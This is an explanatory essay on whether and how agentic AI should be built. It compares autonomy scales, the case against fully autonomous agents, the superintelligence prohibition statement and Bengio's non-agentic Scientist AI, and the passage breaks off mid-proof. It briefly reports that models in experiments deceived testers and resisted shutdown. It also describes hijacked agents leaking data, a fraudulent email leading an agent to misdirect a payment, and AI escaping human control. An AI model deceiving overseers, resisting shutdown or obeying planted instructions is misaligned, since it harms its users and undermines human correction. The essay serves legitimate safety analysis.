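# Whether agentic AI should be built, and under what conditions

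## What an AI agent is and what the question asks

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human direction. Software that reads a customer's message, checks the stock list, sends a reply and books the delivery is an agent under this definition, while a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not. People draw the boundary in different places. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition. It lists features that agents usually share: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, in pursuit of a goal that a user has set.

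Agents of this kind are sold and widely used, but people who know the technology well disagree about whether anyone should build them, and under what conditions.

Suppose the owner of an eight-person kitchen-fitting firm subscribes to an AI assistant that handles the firm's email, calendar and payments. An invoice arrives from a worktop supplier. The assistant reads the email, finds the delivery in the calendar, checks that the amounts agree, pays through the firm's bank connection and writes back to confirm. The owner had told it only to keep the suppliers paid, and it chose the steps and their order itself.

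The assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer adds standing instructions, a memory of earlier exchanges, and tools, which are pieces of software that carry out actions such as sending an email or moving money when the model calls them. The model writes out a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until the job is done. Without the tools, the assistant would be a chatbot. One company may therefore train the model while another turns it into an agent by connecting tools to it, and a rule aimed at "whoever builds agents" has to specify which company it applies to.

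### Autonomy and action-space

An agent's action-space is the set of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far the agent, rather than a person, decides what to do next. According to IMDA, autonomy depends on how involved humans are and on the agent's instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves the agent much less to decide than "use your own judgement" does.

An agent's action-space and its autonomy can each grow without the other. For example, an assistant might at first be able only to read its owner's calendar, and have to ask her before every step. If she then lets it send email, and later make payments, but still requires it to ask, its action-space has grown to include the firm's bank account while its autonomy is unchanged. Another assistant might only be able to read the inbox and save draft replies in a folder. At first the owner tells it which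 messages to answer and how, but later she tells it to use its own judgement and leaves it running overnight. Its autonomy has grown a good deal, but the worst outcome is still a folder of bad drafts because its action-space is the same.

IMDA grades an agent's permissions by whether its tools run in a sandbox (a sealed environment from which the agent can affect nothing else), reach the firm's own systems, or reach other people's. It also separates permission to read from permission to write. These distinctions are harder to apply to a computer-use agent, which works a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, because a single permission lets it do nearly everything its user could do on the same computer.

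Action-space limits the damage a bad decision can do, and autonomy affects the odds that somebody catches the decision in time. An owner who is nervous about the assistant can reduce either one. She might remove the bank connection, or keep it and add an approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's consent.

Approval checkpoints are one form of human oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets people understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. Oversight takes time. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day and the owner spends thirty seconds approving each one, approvals take her an hour and forty minutes a day, which removes much of the reason for having the assistant. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends checkpoints at significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns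 of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because it is usually right.

### Five roles for the user

The most widely adopted scale of autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay by three University of Washington researchers, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement" and names each level after the user's role. The table lists the five levels, with the kitchen firm's invoices added as an illustration.

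| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What control the user keeps | The firm's invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | Full control of the work | The owner asks for the matching order, checks it and pays |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Can edit the plan and take over at any time | The owner handles disputed invoices while the assistant prepares the routine ones |
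| 3. Consultant | The agent leads over long stretches and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give feedback, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly | The assistant plans the month's payments and asks which suppliers matter most |
| 4. Approver | The agent plans and acts, and turns to the user only when something blocks it | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, signs off consequential actions | The assistant pays everyone and asks for a yes above £5,000 |
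| 5. Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The assistant pays everyone; the owner reads the log |

Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the Knight levels to sort a company's agents by risk. It traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and to the car industry's levels of automated driving.

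These labels can mislead when they are repeated without their definitions. In the Knight scale, the "consultant" is the human, and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a different scale with a level called "AI as a consultant", which means nearly the opposite: the machine contributes only when a person calls on it. Accounts of the Knight scale's top level also differ. ARC says the user of a level 5 agent can only monitor it, whereas Feng and colleagues give that user an off-switch that halts all activity. That is a large difference for a person watching £9,000 leave the account. IMDA cites the Knight essay but uses four degrees of involvement, with no separate place for the consultant. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, who oppose fully autonomous agents, rank agents on their own scale.

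In the Knight definition, Feng and colleagues count as a "user" any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request. An agent that takes orders from another agent at every step is therefore at level 1, even if no person is directly involved. This definition suits engineers who want to know how the parts of a system will fit together. But to show whether a human is in charge, the level has to describe the whole chain of agents, up to the person who started it.

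The essay's main argument is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues sketch how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request at each level. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report with data analysis. No experiment supports the sketches, and Feng and colleagues concede that capability influences autonomy, but the argument seems right as far as it goes. A company that ships an agent with no approval step has decided to leave it out, and cannot blame the model's ability for that. The sketches don't address the harder question of whether the company could keep to a lower level while its competitors sell a higher one.

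A low level of autonomy does not guarantee low risk, either. Feng and colleagues describe two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a simple approval from its user first. A safety test that scores only unaided success would rate the second agent safer, though the risks are similar if the user is willing. Approvers can also stop paying attention and approve everything, and the agent may fail to recognise which actions are serious enough to ask about. The essay leaves both problems open.

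It does propose a use for the levels. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or a new working environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. So if the kitchen firm's assistant gained a bank connection after certification, its developer would have to renew the certificate, even if the assistant still asked permission exactly as before.

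### Four decisions inside the word "build"

Arguments about building agents often run together four decisions that different people make at different times.

The first decision is whether to research agents by studying how a model can plan, use tools or recover from its mistakes. The second is whether to train a particular model to do these things well, which takes a great deal of computing power and produces a file that people can copy or steal. The company then decides whether to use the model for its own programming and research, which is usually called internal deployment. It also decides whether to release the model to outsiders, either through a service it can switch off or as a download it cannot withdraw. Deployment means putting a system to use, and covers both internal use and release. Outsiders make further deployment decisions after release, as the kitchen-fitter does when she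 connects the bank account.

Internal deployment gets the least public attention, but it is already heavy. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 agents at the company completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

The gap between use and release is even clearer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has three internal models better than any the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.) Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point at which its models help its own research make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and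 to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. A company could cross that threshold without releasing anything, so a law that applied only at release would not cover it.

Outsiders can check internal use only as far as the company lets them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at the company was running at about twice the pace of a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the estimate.

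### What agents can do, and why that does not settle it

METR also produces the most quoted measure of agents' ability, the time horizon, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

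In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. A rule based on the length of task that agents can manage will probably rely on a badly outdated number by the time it takes effect.

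A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would take, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier.

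How much worse agents do on real tasks is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies, using a standard of 80% success instead of 50%. He finds that agents meet this standard on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain because his benchmark figures for the newest models are extrapolations. The two sets of numbers are compatible, because agents succeed at long, well-specified jobs about half the time and still fail at some short, vague ones. Inside OpenAI, too, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

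Better performance does not settle whether agents should be built. It increases the gains and weakens the objection that agents do not work well enough to be useful, but it also makes an agent more effective when its instructions are bad or a thief is directing it. A success rate also does not show who bears the failures. An assistant that handles 99 invoices in 100 correctly might be well worth using for the kitchen-fitter but a serious nuisance to the supplier whose invoice it gets wrong, and a higher benchmark score would not settle how to weigh that benefit against the harm.

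### The possible answers, and five questions to put to them

People who have thought about this tend to land on one of five positions, or on a mixture.

- Do not build agents. The risks outweigh the gains, or nobody can yet show that they don't.
- Build only systems that do not act. The kitchen firm gets software that reads invoices, flags odd ones and forecasts its cash, and a person makes every payment.
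- Build up to a limit. The limit might fall on autonomy (nothing beyond the approver level), on action-space (no access to money) or on how capable the underlying model is.
- Build when stated conditions are met, for instance after outside testing or once there is an off-switch that demonstrably works.
- Build, and correct harms afterwards through repairs, refunds and the courts.

The positions differ on who bears the burden of proof. The last position allows an agent to go ahead until an objector can point to a danger or an injury, while a policy of conditions requires the developer to show safety first. One person can also hold different positions on different decisions, for example by supporting research on agents while opposing the release of the most capable ones.

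Five questions help us choose between these positions in a particular case: what is gained, who bears the risk, whether harm can be undone, who can stop the agent, and who is accountable for it. Suppose a thief writes to the kitchen firm posing as its worktop supplier and gives new bank details, and the assistant pays £9,000 into the thief's account.

The assistant saves the owner time, perhaps several hours a week. But the same assistant at a lower level of autonomy might save her most of those hours and still show her a change of bank details before it paid, so a fair comparison credits full autonomy with only the extra time it saves.

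Some of the risk falls on the owner, who chose the assistant, but some also falls on the supplier waiting to be paid and on customers whose addresses are in the inbox. The supplier and customers are third parties, meaning people exposed to an agent's actions who neither built it nor chose to use it, and the owner's consent does not cover them.

Whether the harm can be undone depends more on the action than on the agent. The assistant can move an appointment back. The bank may recover a payment if somebody notices quickly. An email that discloses a customer's details cannot be taken back once a stranger has read it. IMDA counts reversibility among the main factors in an agent's risk, alongside the scope of its actions and its autonomy.

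The owner may be able to switch the agent off, but she may be asleep when it acts. The bank can block a transfer that looks wrong, and the company that runs the agent can suspend the account, but only if the software runs on its machines rather than hers. Each of them has to know that something is happening, and the agent may complete the payment in less time than it takes to read an alert.

It is also unclear who should answer for the loss. The owner gave the instruction, one company sold the assistant, another trained the model, and the bank let the payment through, so each can blame the others. IMDA warns that having several parties involved at different stages can diffuse accountability, and it advises organisations to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with their suppliers.

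## The argument that fully autonomous agents should not be built

One of the best-known arguments against building agents applies only to the most autonomous ones. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) accept that less autonomous agents can be worth having, but oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". This definition is from the paper's February 2025 version, which they revised in October. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers.

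### A scale based on program flow

An ordinary computer program follows a path, called the program flow, that a developer set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of that path the model decides. They adapted the ranking from a post about smolagents, Hugging Face's toolkit for building agents, and published an earlier version in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). In the table, a function is a piece of code that does one job, such as sending a payment. The last column adds the kitchen firm as an example.

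| Level | What the model does | Who is in control | In the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that has no effect on program flow | The human | The model summarises an invoice and the program displays the summary |
| Router | Picks between paths the developer wrote | The human decides how functions work, the system when to run them | The model labels a message "invoice" or "complaint" and the program does the rest |
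| Tool call | Picks a tool and fills in the details | The human decides what gets done, the system how | The model fills in the payee and the amount on a payment |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what comes next and when to stop | The human decides which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how | The model reads the email, checks the calendar, pays and replies |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system | The model writes a program to reorganise the firm's accounts, and runs it |

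Unlike this scale, the Knight scale ranks agents by the user's role. An assistant that pays the invoices without its owner ever checking on it would be at the top of the Knight scale, but it is only a multi-step agent on the Hugging Face scale. A coding agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, but it would rank lower on the Knight scale if it waited for a programmer's consent before every command. Feng and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face paper uses "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. They distinguish the two, and count an agent's tools towards its agency.

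A Swedish group uses nearly the same slogan but defines full autonomy in yet another way. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level model from 1990 in which the highest level is a system that develops its own objectives. It calls such a system fully autonomous if it also lacks responsible human oversight. An assistant that decided, unprompted, that the kitchen firm should drop its worktop supplier might qualify even if it wrote no code. People who agree that full autonomy is unacceptable may therefore want to forbid quite different systems.

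### Fourteen values and three patterns of risk

Mitchell and colleagues searched research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles for statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm might come of them. They grouped the recurring selling points under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered what would happen to each value as an agent moved up the scale. They describe the list as an incomplete starting point.

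Some risks are present at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model. For example, a language model that produces fluent falsehoods will produce them whether it is summarising an invoice or paying it.

For other values, more autonomy brings both gains and losses. An accurate agent saves more time the more it does, but an agent that makes mistakes over many steps can leave problems that take longer to fix than the original job would have taken. On helpfulness, Mitchell and colleagues imagine an agent that guides a blind person through busy staircases, but they also expect some people to lose their jobs to agents.

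The argument depends mainly on the remaining risks, which grow with autonomy and include risks to privacy, security and safety. A value can also fit more than one pattern. For example, inaccuracy starts in the model and gets worse when an early error feeds into later steps.

The security argument shows why Mitchell and colleagues single out the top level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent can write new code and open routes that no developer considered. Mitchell and colleagues give safety the most weight, partly because people could die and partly because an unsafe agent exposes people to other harms. For example, someone who hijacks an agent might make it send out its owner's confidential information, use that information to empty her accounts, and find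 the next victims among her contacts.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The models inside agents make errors that developers cannot reliably predict.
2. Each step up the scale moves control from people to the system.
3. With less human control, errors and attacks do more harm, and the gravest of them threaten lives.
4. An agent that can write and run any code could override whatever control people had kept.
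5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How much better depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and the part that people play.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents become more helpful as they move up the scale, and their appendix lists complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems among the benefits of full autonomy. They could answer that full autonomy should be compared with the level just below it, and that a multi-step agent delivers nearly all of the same benefits. That is probably right for the kitchen firm but much less plausible for programming, where the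 job is to write and run new code. Fortune (2026), reporting on always-on agents, similarly finds that deep automation is already possible in structured fields like coding and mathematics, but that critical business processes need a reliability that is hard to achieve when an agent runs unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues, who define a fully autonomous agent as one that works without any user involvement, also expect its risks to outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a person who intervened would add mistakes, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where nothing the agent does can affect the outside world.

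### How well the evidence supports it

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that risk rises with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a result of their analysis, but the analysis is a classification, based on reading what others had written and judging how each value would fare. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, or give the same task to agents at different levels and compare the damage.

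Most of the judgements are sensible, but some are inconsistent. The main text treats the risk from humanlike behaviour as growing with autonomy, while the appendix treats it as mixed. The appendix also describes a simple processor's output as completely predictable, although the main text counts inconsistency among the flaws that every level inherits from the model. The entries for the top level tend to describe the worst case, such as an agent that acts on fictional scenarios and cannot be corrected, while those for the lower levels are closer to what usually happens. This difference would make the table show a steep rise in risk at the top level even if the actual risk did not rise steeply.

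Adewumi and colleagues cite a count of AI incidents in the news, kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but it doesn't fill the gap. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose past 600 after February 2023. It covers all kinds of AI and ends in January 2024, most of a year before companies began to market agents heavily. It also depends on how much journalists write about AI, which changed a great deal after ChatGPT came out.

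A proper test would hold the tasks and tools fixed, vary the agent's autonomy and count the harms per task. Ordinary use can't easily provide such a test, because agents with more autonomy often also have more tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the loss of human oversight to both broader access to tools and the degree of autonomy granted.

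The historical example in the Hugging Face paper shows the same difficulty. In 1980, American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a lesson about giving up control to autonomous systems. But the computers only reported a threat, which puts them near the bottom of the scale of autonomy. The danger came from what a false report could set off. The episode is a good reason to require a human check before any grave and irreversible action, however autonomous the system that recommends it.

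### Autonomy or action-space

Several of the harms that worry Mitchell and colleagues have more to do with the actions available to an agent than with its autonomy. For example, they warn that an agent given access to a bank account to buy things for its owner could drain the account. It could do that with the payment function it already has, without any new code.

Mitchell gave another example in a podcast interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people use agents to summarise their email, and others use them to write social media posts. An agent with both abilities could publish what a friend had written in confidence, along with invented details that sound true. Combining the two abilities would not move the agent up the scale. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, a highly autonomous agent that runs day and night without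 supervision but can do very little harm because it has access only to a calculator.

The best reply is that the ability to write code is more than one extra permission, because it lets an agent make tools that nobody gave it, and the developer can then no longer list everything the agent might do. This is a good reason to treat code-writing agents with particular care, but it does not justify drawing the line at code, because a computer-use agent has a similarly open-ended range of actions without writing any. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such an agent, which operates the screen as a person does, could delete files, impersonate its user or spend money on a stored card without setting off a warning. Yet their scale can class it as a multi-step agent, which their conclusion allows.

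If the purpose is to prevent serious harm, it makes more sense to first limit what an agent can access, and then limit its autonomy where that access has to be broad.

### Whether coding agents have crossed the line

By the wording of the scale, developers built fully autonomous agents some time ago. The paper's table illustrates full autonomy with two commands, one that creates code from a user's request and one that runs it. Coding agents now do this routinely, including inside the AI companies.

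Shortly after the paper appeared, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus and marketed it as fully autonomous. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell called it an example of what she had been worried about.

The definition in the paper's text is narrower than the one in its table because it adds the words "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell relied on this difference in the May 2025 podcast. She said that full autonomy is a spectrum, since an agent may write and run its own code inside or outside a sandbox. In her view, the risk is highest for agents that have no secure environment and are not limited to set functions. By her account, Manus ran in a secure environment, and Hugging Face supplies sandboxes for agents built with its toolkit.

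The argument survives under the narrower definition, but much then depends on what counts as a constraint. Every agent operates under some limit, if only the permissions of the account it uses. Even an agent that a programmer runs on her own laptop, with her passwords saved in the browser, is limited in this way. The fourth premise suggests a better test, which is whether the agent can remove or get around its limits by itself. An agent in a sandbox it cannot escape would count as constrained. The agent on the laptop might not, because it could change the settings that restrict it.

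Mitchell does not think today's sandboxes are foolproof. Language models sometimes call on software that doesn't exist, and attackers have begun to create software with the invented names to gain access. Even a little code can do permanent damage. Mitchell described losing three months of her own work to a single deletion command that she ran one folder too high. An approval checkpoint would not necessarily have caught her mistake, since she meant to run the command.

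Her position in the interview was more conditional than the paper's title, and closer to building when stated conditions are met than to refusing to build. She still thought the foreseeable harms of full autonomy outweighed the benefits, but she expected developers to build and deploy such systems without human constraints anyway, and saw the practical task as improving security alongside them. She wanted guarantees of safety comparable to differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what anyone can learn about one person from a set of data. She also favoured models trained for a single kind of task, which have less scope to do something unexpected elsewhere. She said developers need such advances "in order to be able to increase autonomy in these systems".

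### The Statement on Superintelligence

Mitchell and colleagues extend their argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. They write that if anyone develops it, humans should always keep some control. Mitchell sees a conflict because developers want AGI to find solutions that nobody has thought of, but they have to anticipate what an agent will come up with to make it safe.

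A later proposal deals with this problem by asking developers not to build the most capable systems at all for now. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place until two conditions held:

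- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 2,000 people had signed when The Daily Beast reported on it the same day. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

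The signatories have little else in common. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The worry is shared across political parties, though the signatories may not agree on what they are asking for.

The comments the institute published suggest that they don't. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell says the statement is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, a far higher standard than most technologies are held to. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would by definition be a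 power that humans could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never hold and the prohibition is permanent.

Russell's description also leaves out the second condition, public support. A system that every expert considered safe would remain forbidden if the public did not want it. This is defensible, since superintelligence would affect nearly everyone, and few of them would have taken part in building it. But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, or how to determine whether it does.

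The institute's own poll, which covered only the United States, illustrates the difficulty. It found that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people can dislike the absence of regulation without opposing superintelligence, and others may have had no opinion. A company that wanted the prohibition lifted could interpret a poll just as loosely to support its own case.

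Scientific consensus raises similar questions. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, whether those who work for AI companies are among them, and how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows. The statement names no body to settle these questions. The scientists would also be agreeing on a prediction about a machine that does not yet exist.

Enforcement is a further problem. A regulator cannot wait for proof that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything, because by then the system would already exist. The legal limit would have to apply earlier, to something measurable such as computing power or test scores, though both are imperfect measures of what a system can do. The definition is also unsettled. Hardin's announcement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold that would bring the prohibition into force sooner.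 The rule would also have to bind developers in every country able to train such a system, and the statement does not explain how.

### For and against a prohibition

The strongest reason to prohibit a technology in advance is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Repairs, refunds and lawsuits work tolerably well when an agent pays the wrong invoice, but not when an AI system kills many people or permanently escapes human control. Many researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Even if the true figure is far lower, it is reasonable to ask developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, rather than wait for objectors to show that it is dangerous.

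Competition is another reason. Mitchell observes that a company may want to act responsibly and still lose users to a faster rival. A prohibition that bound every company would let the cautious ones hold back without losing users to rivals, which voluntary restraint cannot do.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, argues that agents could cause harm even when they do what their owners want. He imagines a society in which everyone has an agent that bargains on their behalf, and compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. An AI trained to win will never swerve, so when two of them play each other, both drivers die. More human oversight of each agent separately might not help, since each owner would still want to win.

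However, a prohibition would give up benefits that even its supporters recognise, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have been helped. Adewumi and colleagues respond to the argument that human involvement slows progress by saying that removing people would leave them with nothing meaningful to contribute. That may be true, but it doesn't address the harm of delay to someone waiting for a medicine. The researchers praise the companies' safety measures but also call for human oversight, because the measures do not guarantee safety. Oversight does not guarantee it either, and they leave developers and other interested parties to decide what it should involve in each case.

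How well a prohibition works also depends on who can break it. Training a superintelligent system would probably take enormous computing power, so a government would have relatively few companies to watch. But anyone with access to a capable model can use an ordinary computer to turn it into an agent that writes and runs its own code, and no one can recall the models that people have already downloaded. A prohibition on such agents would mostly restrain the companies that obey rules, which are also the ones most likely to use a sandbox.

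Some scientists have proposed a narrower rule, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites this proposal, which came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries. Because the rule forbids an act rather than a level of ability, a company's staff could more easily tell when they were about to break it. But it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who signs off on a month of research by thousands of agents has in some sense approved it, while knowing little about what the agents will do.

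The case for a prohibition is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for coding agents. Superintelligence could do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk, and few developers could cause that harm. However, the two conditions for lifting the prohibition need much more work. Requiring coding agents to stay within limits they cannot change would address most of what Mitchell and colleagues fear while preserving most of the benefit. It would not answer Acemoglu's objection, because the agents he describes do damage while staying within their limits. He would prefer AI that advises people and leaves the decisions to them.

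## The proposal to build AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has worked out in some detail how to build the kind of AI that Acemoglu prefers. He calls it Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and do nothing else. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to build it.

A kitchen fitter could ask such a system how likely an invoice is to be genuine, then pay it herself. But LawZero's first priority is to connect the predictor to other companies' AI agents so that it can check their actions before they happen.

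### Why agency is the danger

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that AI becomes dangerous when it combines high capability with agency. They break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it
- affordances, roughly a system's action-space
- goal-directedness, a tendency to favour one outcome over another, as a chess program favours winning over losing

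Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only affordance would be to give out probabilities. They expect removing the goals to be enough by itself, with the limit on affordances as a backup. Mitchell and colleagues object to software that writes and runs its own code, whereas Bengio is more concerned with whether the software has goals that nobody chose.

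Such goals could come from the way companies train AI. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model first learns to imitate writing by people who were pursuing their own goals. Companies then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If human raters give the scores, flattery can score better than the truth. Staying in operation also helps with almost any goal, so a capable goal-seeking system may resist being switched off even if nobody trained it to.

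Reinforcement learning also seems to make models worse at plain prediction. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found that this training pushes a model away from predicting the full range of human text and towards behaving like a coherent agent.

In experiments, models have already deceived their testers and resisted shutdown, but these behaviours fall far short of a permanent loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely such a loss is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. The argument is much weaker for agents with narrow abilities, and they accept that specialised agents, such as the software in a self-driving car, might be safe enough to use.

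### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI would have two main parts. The first, a world model, would propose theories of cause and effect that could explain the data it has received, and weight each one by its fit to the data and its simplicity. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes ten more bits to state than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

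The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It approximates a weighted average of the probabilities implied by all the theories. Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, but one implies a 40% chance that the drug will harm a certain patient and the other implies none. Ordinary training might settle on either theory. The inference machine should answer 20%, which is high enough to make a doctor stop and check.

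The two parts can help each other learn. The world model can generate artificial examples for the inference machine to practise on, much as programs surpassed people at the board game Go by playing games generated from its rules. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to develop. In scientific research, the system could suggest the experiments most likely to show which theory is right, and people would carry them out.

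LawZero would also change the training data. Its software would record measurements, proven theorems and the results of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's statement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "Red is the best color", which the software would record as one person's expressed preference. When the data contain a claim, the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Users can then get the probability that something is true, instead of what a person would be likely to write about it.

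This would help against the thief who emails the kitchen firm with new bank details. The predictor would receive the email as "someone wrote that the supplier's details have changed", and one possible explanation is fraud.

### What the 2026 safety case proves

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objected that a system trained only to predict might still end up with hidden goals. The commenter wrote that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its picture of the world is wrong.

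In July 2026, LawZero published a formal reply, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's answers. The main defence it proposes is consequence-invariance, a rule that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, developers would score the predictor only against a fixed set of data, and could not choose between two versions by seeing whose forecasts turned out better after release.

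The proof concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. "Dangerous" here means that using the predictor, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the chance of some specified harm by more than the designers allow. The proof sorts all possible predictors into groups with about the same training score, and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts.
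- C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

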